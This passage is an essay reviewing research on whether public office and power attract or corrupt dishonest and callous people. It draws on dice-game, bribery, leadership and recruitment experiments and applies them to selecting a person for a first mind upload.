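*Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (2021) casts doubt on the idea that corrupt governments attract dishonest people and clean ones attract honest people, which would tend to keep each country as it is. Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues tested about 1,200 students in Russia with a dice game, a bribery game and a chance to give to charity. Transparency International ranked Russia 138th out of 180 countries for clean government in 2018, well below India at 78th. In 2011, Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, had worried that young people wanted government jobs because corruption was a quick way to get rich.

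At a leading Moscow university, however, students who wanted public sector careers cheated less, bribed less and gave more to charity than those who wanted private sector careers. The pattern was weaker for the federal civil service, the most elite public career, whose applicants resembled future private sector workers in some ways. At a regional university, would-be civil servants bribed less but cheated more.

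The earlier results from India came from a mixture of ordinary government jobs, and the kind of job may matter. *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries* (Gans-Morse, 2022) studied students at an elite law academy in Ukraine. Those who hoped to become judges, prosecutors or investigators were more willing to cheat or bribe, and less altruistic, than those who planned to become defense attorneys or commercial lawyers. A judge or prosecutor can decide a case in return for money, which few employees of a school or museum can do.

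| Students tested | Public career | Compared with students who preferred other careers |
|---|---|---|
| Bangalore, India | Government jobs | Cheated more |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | Public administration | Cheated less |
| Moscow, Russia | Public sector jobs | Cheated and bribed less |
| Regional university, Russia | Civil service | Bribed less, cheated more |
| Law academy, Ukraine | Judge, prosecutor or investigator | Cheated or bribed more |

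Pay may explain some of these differences. Public employees generally earn less than private ones in Denmark and Russia, but in most developing countries they often earn more. People who mainly want money, honestly or otherwise, may therefore go into business in Denmark and Russia. Gans-Morse and colleagues also suggest that Russian officials may become corrupt only after they start work, that the two universities may be unusually honest places, or that some students may believe in the state's goals.

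Barfort and colleagues asked the Danish students to choose between their preferred public and private jobs at various salaries. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner (about $3,300) more per month, students who chose the public job cheated 31 percent of the time, and those who chose the private job cheated 43 percent of the time. The gap shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. The choices were hypothetical, and the estimates at the extremes are rough because few students chose the worse-paid job when the difference in pay was very large.

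This seems to contradict Caselli and Morelli's model, in which higher rewards improve the pool of candidates. Both results can be right, because raising pay attracts whoever the lower salary had put off. In the model, those are able people with well-paid alternatives, or honest people who won't supplement their salary with bribes. In Denmark, they seem to be people who care a lot about money, and such people cheat more. Barfort and colleagues note that the economist Timothy Besley's theory of politicians' pay had predicted that higher salaries could attract more dishonest candidates. But where officials can easily take bribes, a low salary does little to deter people who expect to live on them.

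*Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* reports that, among 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries, those in more corrupt countries cheated more. This is consistent with corrupt governments attracting dishonest people, but students in those countries might cheat more whatever career they want. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the prospective public employees with classmates who want other careers.

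Almost all of this evidence concerns the civil service. Elected office offers more fame and more chance to shape a country, but less job security, so a vain person might want to be a minister but not a tax official. The dice studies are therefore better evidence that a job's terms affect who wants it than that politicians are honest in Denmark or dishonest in India.

### Able politicians may not be kind ones

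Research on elected politicians covers their ability more than their character. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and three other economists used Swedish population records to compare politicians with the people they represent. When Swedish men enlisted for military service, they took an intelligence test, and a psychologist interviewed them to judge their leadership potential.

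Men who later became local politicians or members of parliament had done better on both measures than the general population. They had also done better than their own siblings, so a privileged upbringing can't explain the whole difference. Their parents' incomes and occupations were fairly close to those of the general population.

These results go against the prediction that incompetent people have an advantage in entering politics. One reason may be that most local politicians in Sweden keep their ordinary jobs, so an able engineer can sit on the council without giving up her salary. In Caselli and Morelli's model, this means that able people give up little income by taking office. The results might differ in a country where politics is a poorly paid full-time job, or where criminals threaten honest officials.

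A ruthless person can have all the qualities that a psychologist looks for when judging whether a young man could lead soldiers, such as initiative, persistence and steadiness under stress. The dice studies suggest that choosing people for ability has little effect on how honest the chosen group is. Cheating was unrelated to memory and arithmetic scores among the Indian students, and to school grades among the Danish ones.

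Hanna and Wang found that cheating predicted the wish for a government job about equally well among more and less able students, so a difficult entrance exam would probably leave the honesty of the applicant pool unchanged. In theory, the exam could make the pool either more or less honest. Pay in the Indian government depends little on ability, so a very able student who works there gives up a good private salary. Something else must attract her, perhaps the satisfaction of public service or the prospect of bribes. If bribes are the main attraction, the exam might select the most corrupt applicants. But able people also need less time and money to prepare for the exam, so they need less compensation, which might have the opposite effect.

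To find out whether politics selects for callousness, researchers would have to compare candidates with people who never ran, to see who comes forward, and winners with losers, to see whom parties and voters prefer. Sweden has the records to do this for intelligence because its military tested recruits, but armies do not routinely test recruits for callousness.

### Judging politicians from a distance

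Voters may be worse than colleagues at detecting dark traits, because most voters never meet the candidates. They see speeches, advertisements and interviews, which candidates prepare in advance and which reward confidence. Party members who have worked with someone for ten years know that person much better. A party that chooses its own candidates could filter out some callous people before voters see them, if it cares more about a candidate's decency than about winning. Hayek's argument about who can assemble a following is a reason to doubt that parties always have this preference.

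Politicians' answers to questionnaires are of limited use because presenting themselves well is part of their job. Direct questions also worked badly in the Indian data. Students who agreed that businesses in India need to pay bribes were slightly less likely to want government jobs, and similar questions did not predict which nurses would skip work. The dice game predicted both the students' job preferences and the nurses' absences. A game that rewards lying would probably reveal more about politicians' honesty than direct questions would, although it would not measure cruelty.

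The main alternative is to ask experts to rate candidates' personalities. The political scientist Alessandro Nai, whose work linked dark traits to negative campaigning, collected such ratings from scholars who follow politics in the candidates' countries. This lets researchers compare many candidates who would never agree to a personality test. But critics object that the raters' own politics bias their judgments, so that a scholar who dislikes a candidate's policies may rate the candidate as more arrogant than a supporter would.

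Using many raters doesn't solve this problem if most of them lean the same way. If three-quarters of the experts are on the left and each adds half a point to right-wing candidates' narcissism scores, while the rest add half a point to left-wing candidates' scores, the average will overstate the narcissism of right-wing candidates relative to left-wing ones by a quarter of a point. Giving the two groups of experts equal weight would remove that particular bias. Ratings are more credible still when a candidate's supporters and opponents agree on them.

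Even politically neutral experts may judge a candidate's character by his campaign. If they call a candidate callous because he runs vicious advertisements, their ratings of callousness will correlate with vicious advertisements. Althaus and Baumann cite a study by Gallagher and Allen, who found that American presidents with higher scores for altruism were less likely to use military force. That may be a real effect of character, but anyone who rates a president after the event knows which wars he started, and this may affect the rating.

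Expert ratings of candidates also can't show that politicians are worse than the public, because the experts don't rate ordinary citizens. The ratings are more useful for comparing candidates. If candidates whom both sides considered callous won more often than their rivals, that would be evidence that selection by others favors callousness. A high average callousness score among candidates would not be evidence of this, since political scientists may have a low opinion of politicians in general.

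### What the lives of dictators can show

Althaus and Baumann rely heavily on biographical evidence about Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were responsible for the deaths of millions. Their private cruelty is better evidence of sadism than the number of deaths, because a ruler can order mass killing out of ideology or fear, or cause a famine by refusing to abandon a disastrous policy. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing particular victims and made their loved ones watch. Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said that Hitler watched the film again and again.

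Some of these accounts are more reliable than others. Speer spent much of his later life improving his reputation, and had reason to make Hitler look monstrous in ways that Speer was not. One source on Mao, a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, has been criticized as one-sided by many specialists on China. Althaus and Baumann also treat personality cults as a sign of enormous narcissism. They may often be, but a cult is useful to any dictator, because a rival who believes that everyone else worships the leader will hesitate to conspire against him. The evidence that all three men were callous is sufficient without the doubtful stories, but diagnosing a particular trait in someone long dead is much less certain.

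Studying only the worst rulers can also make callous people seem more likely to gain power than they are. Suppose a century has 200 autocrats and 2 percent of them, or four, are extremely callous, the same share as in the general population. If half of the callous autocrats commit mass murder and only 1 percent of the others do, there will be about four mass murderers. Half of them will be extremely callous, even though callous people were no more likely than others to become autocrats. Biographies of the worst rulers are therefore better evidence of what callous people do with power than of whether they are more likely to seek or win it.

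To study who wins power, researchers would have to start with everyone who competed for it. For example, they could compare Stalin with the other leading Bolsheviks of the early 1920s, using only what people wrote about them at the time. But the writers would often be rivals or allies, and a revolutionary party is already an unusual group.

Other causes contributed to these disasters, including war, economic collapse and extremist movements. Without them, Hitler might have remained an obscure agitator. Althaus and Baumann accept this but argue that individual leaders matter too, at least in autocracies. They cite a 2005 study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who looked at countries whose leaders had died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth changed after these deaths in autocracies but not noticeably in democracies. Since the timing of such deaths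 is largely random, this is good evidence that it matters who rules an autocracy, although it doesn't show that the ruler's kindness or cruelty makes the difference.

The careers of the three dictators suggest that the callous people most likely to reach the top are patient ones. Each spent years building a position inside a party before he controlled a state. Althaus and Baumann argue that people who are cruel, grandiose and manipulative are probably more dangerous if they are not also impulsive, because they can plan and avoid detection. The usual psychopathy scores count impulsiveness as well as callousness, so a reckless petty criminal may score higher than a patient tyrant.

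## Does power attract harmful people, or change whoever holds it?

A leader who behaves badly may have been a bad person before taking power (selection), may have become one while holding it (corruption), or may have had the same faults all along but lacked the opportunity to act on them (revelation). Watching leaders misbehave does little to show which explanation is right.

Suppose 30 of a country's 100 provincial governors take bribes, while 10 in 100 ordinary citizens ever do. Under selection, the 30 were already dishonest when they sought the job. Under corruption, perhaps only 10 were dishonest beforehand, and the job corrupted the other 20. Under revelation, 30 in 100 citizens would take a bribe, but most of them are never offered one because they have nothing to sell. An auditor would find the same 30 bribe-takers in each case.

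Researchers could learn more by appointing 100 randomly chosen citizens to office. If officials take bribes only because dishonest people seek office, about 10 of the 100 would take them. If power corrupts people or reveals what they are like, about 30 would. To tell which of those two it does, the researchers would also need to measure everyone's character beforehand. If power reveals character, those measurements should predict most of the 30, whereas if it corrupts, people who had seemed honest would take bribes too. Even this test is imperfect, because someone who has never been offered more than $50 may not know that he would accept $50,000.

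The study that followed American students into their careers could test whether disagreeable people gain power, but not how having power then affected them, because nobody had assigned power at random.

### Giving students power over other people's money

In many experiments on power, researchers ask participants to remember a time when they had it. Participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly, and remembering power is not the same as having it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues therefore gave students control over real payments in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015).

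The researchers recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school for their first experiment and picked 162 at random as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how much to pay himself or herself and one or three followers in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader with one follower could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points at a total cost of 180. When there were three followers, they shared these losses. Taking extra points therefore always left the group with less money overall.

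In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later repeated the design with students at another European university and analyzed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders made a selfish choice in each study. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others are observed shares.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
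|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Leaders with a fourth option were more selfish in both studies, but having more followers made a difference only in the Swiss study. The later result also depends on Giurge and colleagues' decision to leave out 14 leaders from very small sessions, where participants were less anonymous. With these leaders included, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are.

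Neither study clearly shows that power changed anyone's character. The fourth option offered three times as much money as the ordinary selfish one, so a student who turned down 50 points but took 150 may just have faced a bigger temptation. Having more followers also made selfishness less harmful to each one. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that they kept the total loss the same because otherwise leaders with more followers would have had more to gain.

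Giurge and colleagues also looked for a change in how leaders thought. After the leaders learned their role, but before they divided the money, they judged three unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders with three followers put less weight on justice and the common good, scoring about 6 points lower on a measure that averaged 39, or nearly half a standard deviation. This is better evidence of corruption than the choices about money, because the leaders had nothing to gain from their answers.

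But the same leaders were no more selfish with the money than leaders with one follower. Giurge and colleagues did find signs that having more followers increased leaders' selfishness indirectly, by making their reasoning less principled. However, those signs came from a model fitted after seeing the data, and the indirect effect was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender.

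### Did honesty protect leaders from temptation?

The second Swiss experiment comes closer to the ideal test, because Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks beforehand. The final sample included 240 students, 168 of whom served as leaders. Before learning who would lead, participants said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent the generous option and 3 percent the selfish one. The researchers announced these results to everyone.

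Each leader then made 15 decisions in three stages of five, starting with one follower and three options. A random 72 leaders got two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish fourth option in the third, while the other 96 kept the original terms. The stakes were fairly high for a student experiment, since leaders earned $59 on average and up to $98.

Among leaders who had originally rejected the selfish option, 81 percent of those with extra power chose selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of the others. Changes over time are more informative than this gap, part of which may have been there from the start, because the leaders who were about to gain power were already slightly more selfish. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 percent after they gained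 followers, then to 39 percent with the fourth option. For the others, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. The rise after leaders gained followers could be due to chance.

Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected other leaders. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power". Honesty can still be useful in a leader. If power takes an honest leader from one selfish choice in five to two, and a dishonest one from three to four, the honest leader is still much the better choice. Only 72 leaders gained power, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate protective effect.

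Power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. Bendahan and colleagues had predicted such a difference, but the finding needs repeating in a larger sample. Men had more than five times as much testosterone as women on average, so the hormone's effect is hard to separate from other sex differences, even though the researchers adjusted for sex.

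Mead and colleagues (2018) asked whether power makes people more narcissistic, especially those with high testosterone. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they recruited 206 people and told each of them that they had the best leadership score. They then told half that they would be the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half that they would share control equally. Being the boss raised narcissism scores, and praise alone can't explain this because both groups had received the same praise.

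A higher score just after a promotion may reflect a passing mood rather than a lasting change. Even so, the result casts doubt on surveys that find sitting leaders more narcissistic than other people. Mead and colleagues used the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, the usual questionnaire in such research. If being told they will be the boss for a single task raises people's scores, some of the narcissism in those surveys may result from leading rather than explain why people became leaders.

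### Does power make good people better?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), reached a more hopeful conclusion than the Swiss experiments. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more selfishness among people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being a moral person mattered little to their sense of self, and with less selfishness among people with a strong one. This suggests that power mostly reveals the character people already have, good as well as bad.

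Bendahan and colleagues cited this work as a reason to expect that honesty would protect the leaders in their study, but found no sign that it did. The two studies may not conflict. Someone can tell the truth and follow rules without regarding morality as central to who they are. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave their Swiss leaders new ways to make money at other people's expense. People with a strong moral identity might act on it when they feel powerful but still choose selfishly when the reward for selfishness triples.

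Other research also suggests that power strengthens existing tendencies. SPSP describes two experiments in which participants first wrote either favorable or unfavorable thoughts about cheating. Power then increased cheating among those who had written favorable thoughts and reduced it among the others. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), a review of more than 400 studies concluded that power amplifies leaders' existing traits and works mainly through emotion.

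There is even some evidence that power makes people more helpful. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports several studies, with 824 participants in total, in which people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to help others or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. In at least one of the studies, they were also more willing than people in low-power roles. A powerful person can usually do more to help and has less to fear from disapproval.

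*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that briefly making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. The effect varied with how visible the behavior was to other people. The average could be near zero because power makes kind people kinder and selfish people more selfish, but it is at least as likely that a few minutes of feeling powerful hardly affects anyone.

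Holding power may also affect people differently from feeling powerful. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) analyzed 154 papers and found that people who held power felt more powerful, and that this feeling weakened their restraint. But holding power also made them more restrained in a separate way, perhaps because it brings responsibilities and something to lose. Experiments that only make people feel powerful would miss this second effect, and might exaggerate how reckless people become when they actually hold power.

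### Politicians who narrowly won

Luck often decides very close elections, so the narrow winners and losers should be much alike before the vote. Enemark and colleagues (2016) had Zambian politicians from both groups play games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favors. Holding office made them more reciprocal, which is good evidence that office changes behavior outside the laboratory.

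The change may not be for the worse. Legislators normally return favors when they bargain over laws, but officials who take bribes return favors too. The comparison also doesn't measure selection, because the losers had wanted office as much as the winners had. To find out whether unusually reciprocal people run for office, the researchers would have had to test people who never ran.

How people gain power may also affect how they use it. Drazen and Ozbay suggest that elected leaders may show more concern for others than appointed ones because they want to repay the people who chose them. The student leaders in the Swiss experiments owed their followers nothing, so they may have been more selfish than elected leaders would have been. An upload chosen by a laboratory might feel obliged to the laboratory but not to the public.

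Selection can also operate in the laboratory. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a small experiment in which players elected representatives to act for them in a game about contributing to a common goal. Representatives re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. Selfish players mostly voted for selfish representatives and fair players for fair ones, so the outcome depended on the voters as well as the candidates.

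### Do leaders' traits affect large outcomes?

A leader's character matters more if one person can change what happens to a whole country. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) provides the best evidence that one person can. It examines 57 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000, and compares economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. The variance of these changes in growth was 31 percent greater than that of changes at other times in the same countries. If leaders made no difference, it should have been no greater.

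Jones and Olken calculate that a leader who is one standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth. The figure is 2.1 points in autocracies, and the effects were strongest where autocrats faced no political parties or legislature. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterward, though a single case could be a coincidence.

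Jones and Olken also tested Lord Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. If rulers grew steadily worse in office, economic growth should improve more after the death of a long-serving ruler than after the death of a newer one. They found no such pattern. This is weak evidence against gradual corruption, because the sample has only 57 deaths and many other things affect growth. Rulers who last for decades may also have been more capable to begin with, which could hide a decline.

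Jones and Olken use "quality" to mean whatever it is about a leader that affects growth, which could be economic judgment or the choice of advisers. They did not measure character, and a selfish autocrat may want growth too. *Leader Value Added* notes that autocrats usually depend on supporters, and that fast growth helps some of them justify their rule. Jones and Olken found that the deaths were not followed by unusual changes in wars or civil conflict, where cruelty might show more clearly, but wars are rare enough that their study could have missed an effect.

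Research on chief executives does measure a trait, narcissism. In a 2007 study of 111 heads of American computer companies, the management researchers Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick judged narcissism from signs such as the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report, how often he said "I" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next best-paid executive. Companies with more narcissistic heads made more and larger acquisitions, and their results varied more but were no better or worse on average.

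This study doesn't prove that narcissism caused the acquisitions, because boards that already wanted bold strategies may have picked flamboyant people for that reason. Its measures also come from people already in the job, and years of deference could have increased both their narcissism and the size of their photographs. The wide swings are still a reason for caution about uploads, because a society with one dominant upload could not offset losses with gains elsewhere, as an investor can by spreading money across many companies.

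### What this would mean for uploads

If selection causes most of the harm that powerful people do, choosing the right person to upload would prevent much of it. If power changes people, a well-chosen upload could still become harmful later, and its speed would give it more time to do so. Suppose a decent person with great power has a 0.1 percent chance of turning into a tyrant in each year they experience. Over ten years at ordinary speed, the risk is about 1 percent. An upload running a hundred times faster would experience a thousand years in the same decade, and its risk would be about 63 percent. If ambition and callousness have a weak correlation of 0.18, a random volunteer has a 3 percent chance of being among the most callous 1 percent of people. Perfect screening would remove that 3 percent risk but not the 63 percent risk that the upload changes later.

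The 0.1 percent is invented, and nobody has evidence for any particular figure. The Swiss leaders had power over at most three people, for 15 decisions. An upload might have power over millions for what felt to it like centuries, and could copy itself or alter its own mind. The risk might not build up steadily. If power mainly reveals character, most of the danger might appear soon after the upload gained control, and an upload that had behaved well for a century would probably keep doing so.

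Copies of one person might all give way to the same temptation, but copying would also allow a much better experiment. Researchers could start two copies of one person, give only one of them power, and watch how they diverged. Because the copies would start out identical, any lasting difference beyond chance would come from their circumstances. However, the powerful copy would have to believe that its power was real, because a copy that suspected a test would have good reason to behave well until the test ended.

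## Which ways of choosing people would weaken the selection?

Organizers can change what they offer, whom they ask, and whom they accept, though none of these changes how closely ambition and callousness go together in the population. The best evidence is about changing the offer, because researchers have randomly varied the descriptions of real positions in experiments.

### Changing the offer

In 2010, the Zambian government began recruiting paid health workers for remote villages, where religious groups and charities had mostly relied on volunteers. Officials worried that civil service careers would attract people who cared more about promotion than about their neighbors. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two recruitment posters. In 24 of 48 districts, chosen at random, the poster invited people to "boost your career".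 In the other 24, it asked whether they wanted to serve their community. Everyone hired trained together for a year and learned the same things about promotion, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied.

The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results, and more of them hoped to rise in the health ministry (25 percent versus 19 percent). Its applicants also scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on a measure of attachment to their community. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), although the paper's abstract reports that career opportunities attract less prosocial applicants.

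The difference in attachment to the community disappeared once local panels had chosen whom to hire. The panels strongly favored applicants with good exam results. Those hired through the career poster made 29 percent more household visits over 18 months, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower in the areas they served.

Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that very able people could earn more elsewhere, so they apply for a village health job only if they care about the work, while less able people may apply just for the salary. By hiring the most able applicants, the panels also hired people who cared. This would probably not work for choosing a first upload with great power. Nobody has a better-paid alternative to running a country, so able but selfish people would apply too, and ability would no longer be a sign of good motives.

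An experiment in Uganda had a less encouraging result. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied how BRAC, a large charity, recruited women to visit households part-time, giving health checks and selling products such as soap. Earnings varied widely, so BRAC could describe the same job in different ways. Some women read that they would earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), others up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000.

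J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the highest advertised earnings figure attracted three applicants per vacancy and the lowest attracted two. But women who had previously volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, which seems to have changed how they saw the job. In a separate group of women who were asked only for their opinions, the highest figure raised the share who thought the job put making money ahead of improving health from about 40 to 47 percent.

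The women recruited with the lowest figure performed better and carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. About a fifth quit within two years, compared with a third of those recruited with the highest figure. Disappointment may explain some of the extra departures, since a woman who expects 200,000 shillings and earns a tenth of that has good reason to leave, whatever her character. Ashraf and colleagues describe the Ugandan result as the effect of an unpleasant surprise about earnings.

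The two experiments may have had different results because applicants were chosen differently. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people per position and had their exam results. In Uganda, a single BRAC officer chose from two or three applicants. A tempting offer probably does less harm when someone can choose carefully from a large pool, but the rewards also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

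### An appeal to future politicians

Political office is closer to the kind of power at issue here. Before Pakistan elected new village councils in 2015, Gulzar and Khan (2024, *Good Politicians*) picked 9,310 people at random in 192 villages and arranged for them to hear about running. People in 72 villages heard that councilors could help their community, those in another 72 heard that councilors would gain respect and status, and those in the remaining 48 heard only basic information about the elections.

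About 3.9 percent of those in the villages with the community message ran for office, compared with 2.1 percent in the villages with the status message. They were also about twice as likely to win a seat. A year later, Gulzar and Khan compared each council's budget with what a sample of residents wanted. Residents generally preferred spending on services such as water, health and education, while councils preferred roads and other construction. The gap between the budgets and what residents wanted was 13 percent smaller in the villages with the community message.

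The community message had a detectable advantage only when people heard it at public meetings, not in private conversations. Gulzar and Khan cite a survey in which 81 percent of Pakistanis agreed that people enter politics to gain influence and status. Where most people believe this, a decent person who runs for office risks looking selfish, and a public message about service reduces that risk. It also reduces the risk for selfish people, and Gulzar and Khan accept that the message could encourage both kinds to run.

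The better budgets suggest that the new councilors were not mainly selfish people with a good excuse for running. But the residents had heard the message too and may have demanded more from whoever won. Gulzar and Khan found that residents met their councilors no more often in the villages with the community message, but had no record of what anyone said at those meetings.

| Experiment | Offers compared | Who came forward | What happened later |
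|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, Zambia | Career or community service | Career poster: abler applicants, perhaps less attached to their community | Career recruits made 29% more visits |
| Deserranno, Uganda | High, medium or low earnings | High earnings: more applicants, fewer past health volunteers | High-earnings recruits performed worse and quit more often |
| Gulzar and Khan, Pakistan | Helping the community or personal status | Community message: more candidates | Budgets closer to what residents wanted |

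These experiments measured attachment to a village, past volunteering and agreement with statements such as "Helping others brings internal peace", but none measured callousness. A person can score well on all of these measures and still be dangerous with enough power. It is also hard to classify an offer as selfless or selfish. The Zambian community poster promised successful applicants that they would be respected community leaders, while in the Pakistani experiment respect counted as a selfish attraction.

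An appeal to service may even attract some narcissists. *What is malevolence?* describes communal narcissists, who pride themselves on being unusually caring. Becoming the first upload for the good of humanity would suit them very well.

The organizers of a first upload would have to limit the upload's power, not just describe it modestly. Limits such as a fixed term and ordinary speed would deter people who want power, but only if those people believed the limits would hold. Someone who expected to escape the limits would still apply, and might face weaker competition because people who were more honest had believed the limits and stayed away.

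### Asking people who did not apply

Another approach is to let people nominate others, which gives a chance to those who would serve if asked but dislike self-promotion. In Pakistan, the community message also raised the share of people who became candidates and reported that their community had nominated them. That share rose by 1.8 percentage points, as did the share who became candidates overall. This fits the idea that some suitable people were waiting for encouragement, though candidates may also like to say that others asked them to run.

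There is little direct evidence on whether reluctant people make better leaders. The closest research is on people who are prone to guilt, which is relevant because a lack of guilt is a central feature of psychopathy. Krakovsky (2012) describes several studies by Becky Schaumberg and Francis Flynn of Stanford's business school. In one, groups of four or five strangers took a personality test, spent about an hour on tasks such as planning a marketing campaign without an appointed leader, and then rated one another. The members most prone to guilt were the most likely to emerge as leaders, and proneness to guilt predicted this better than extraversion did.

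In another study, Schaumberg and Flynn collected ratings of new business students from their former managers, clients and coworkers. Students who were more prone to guilt were rated as better leaders. These raters knew the students from work, not just from an hour together.

These people took charge of discussions and made sure that everyone had a say, so they were not obviously reluctant. Schaumberg and Flynn distinguish guilt from shame. Someone who spills wine on a coworker's carpet at a party will try to clean it up if they feel guilty, but will want to leave if they feel ashamed. Proneness to shame did not predict leadership. An organization that picks people because they hang back may therefore get people who avoid problems, when it wanted people who feel responsible for solving them.

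Being prone to guilt doesn't always make people gentle. Schaumberg and Flynn also found that guilt-prone managers were more willing to support layoffs to keep a company profitable, apparently because they felt responsible to the organization. An upload with this trait might be loyal to the laboratory that created it and treat outsiders harshly on its behalf.

The main objection to nomination is that ambitious people will adapt to it. They can hint to friends that they would accept if asked, and then pretend to hesitate. Organizers could make this harder by asking many people for names, keeping the list of nominators secret, and asking about conduct from before anyone knew there would be a selection. Someone who starts acting modestly in order to become the first upload can't change how he treated his subordinates ten years ago.

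Nomination also makes the pool of candidates depend on the nominators' judgment instead of the candidates' motives. If a laboratory asked its staff for names, they would probably suggest colleagues who were brilliant and keen on the project. Former subordinates would be better placed to judge how someone uses power, but in some studies subordinates rated narcissistic leaders slightly higher than other people did. It would be safer to ask people who had known the candidate in several roles.

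### Drawing lots

A lottery is the most direct way to stop ambitious people from gaining an advantage. Ancient Athens filled its council of 500 and most of its public offices by lot, although it elected its generals. Only male citizens were eligible, and they generally had to put themselves forward. The Athenians also questioned those selected before they took office, limited most of them to a year, and examined their conduct afterward.

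A lottery that everyone enters and nobody refuses brings the share of dangerous people among those chosen down to the population average, but no lower. Althaus and Baumann see some merit in random selection, but point out that a good selection procedure could bring malevolence below that average.

A lottery also loses much of its benefit if people can refuse. Suppose that the desire for power again has a correlation of 0.18 with callousness, that the organizers write to people at random, and that those with the strongest desire for power accept:

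- If half accept, about 1.4 percent of them will come from the most callous 1 percent of people.
- If a tenth accept, about 2 percent will.
- If one in a hundred accepts, 3 percent will, the same as if the organizers had advertised for volunteers and the keenest 1 percent had replied.

Almost every healthy person would refuse a destructive brain scan, so writing to a million random people and scanning one of the few who agreed would be little better than advertising. It would reach some people who would never have answered an advertisement, but the person scanned would still come from those who wanted the offer most.

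Lots are more useful for choosing among people who have already agreed. A lottery among volunteers doesn't correct self-selection, but it prevents a board from making the selection worse. In the earlier example of a board that prefers confident candidates, the most callous 1 percent of people made up 3 percent of the volunteers, but about 6 percent of those chosen when the board picked the most confident tenth. If the board removed only the less confident half and then drew lots, their share would be about 4 percent.

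A lottery ignores merit, so it wastes any ability the board has to recognize kindness or good judgment. A reasonable compromise is for the board to reject anyone it has good reason to, then draw lots among the rest. Charm would help candidates only to reach the draw, and they would gain nothing by outshining one another. The board could still manipulate the result by rejecting its enemies, so it should have to record its reasons, and outsiders should be able to check them.

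### Screening out dangerous candidates

Althaus and Baumann put more hope in tests for malevolence. They want researchers to develop measures that people cannot easily manipulate, since candidates can lie in interviews and questionnaires.

Such a test would not have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer and 30 of them are dangerous. That 3 percent matches the share of volunteers who come from the most callous 1 percent of people in the model of weak selection. According to *What is malevolence?*, a similar share of people who took surveys on a website about dark traits gave sets of answers that would be concerning in someone with great influence over advanced AI. Suppose also that the test catches 70 percent of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the others.

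| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 21 | 97 | 118 |
| Passed | 9 | 873 | 882 |
| All volunteers | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

About 1 percent of those who pass are dangerous, the same as in the general population, so the test cancels the effect of self-selection. But 97 of the 118 people it rejects, or about four in five, are harmless. Harmless volunteers are so numerous that even a test with a low error rate rejects more of them than there are dangerous people in the pool.

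Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of being rejected. Someone rejected as the first upload loses an opportunity that almost nobody gets, and the organizers don't have to tell anyone why. They could even use a stricter test. If it caught 95 percent of dangerous volunteers but also rejected half of the harmless ones, there would still be 485 harmless people to choose from, and only about 0.3 percent of those who passed would be dangerous. A public test for politicians would be far more harmful, because voters would take a failed test as proof that the candidate was a psychopath. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label their opponents as psychopaths. They also mention the objection that such tests judge people by traits they can't change rather than by what they have done.

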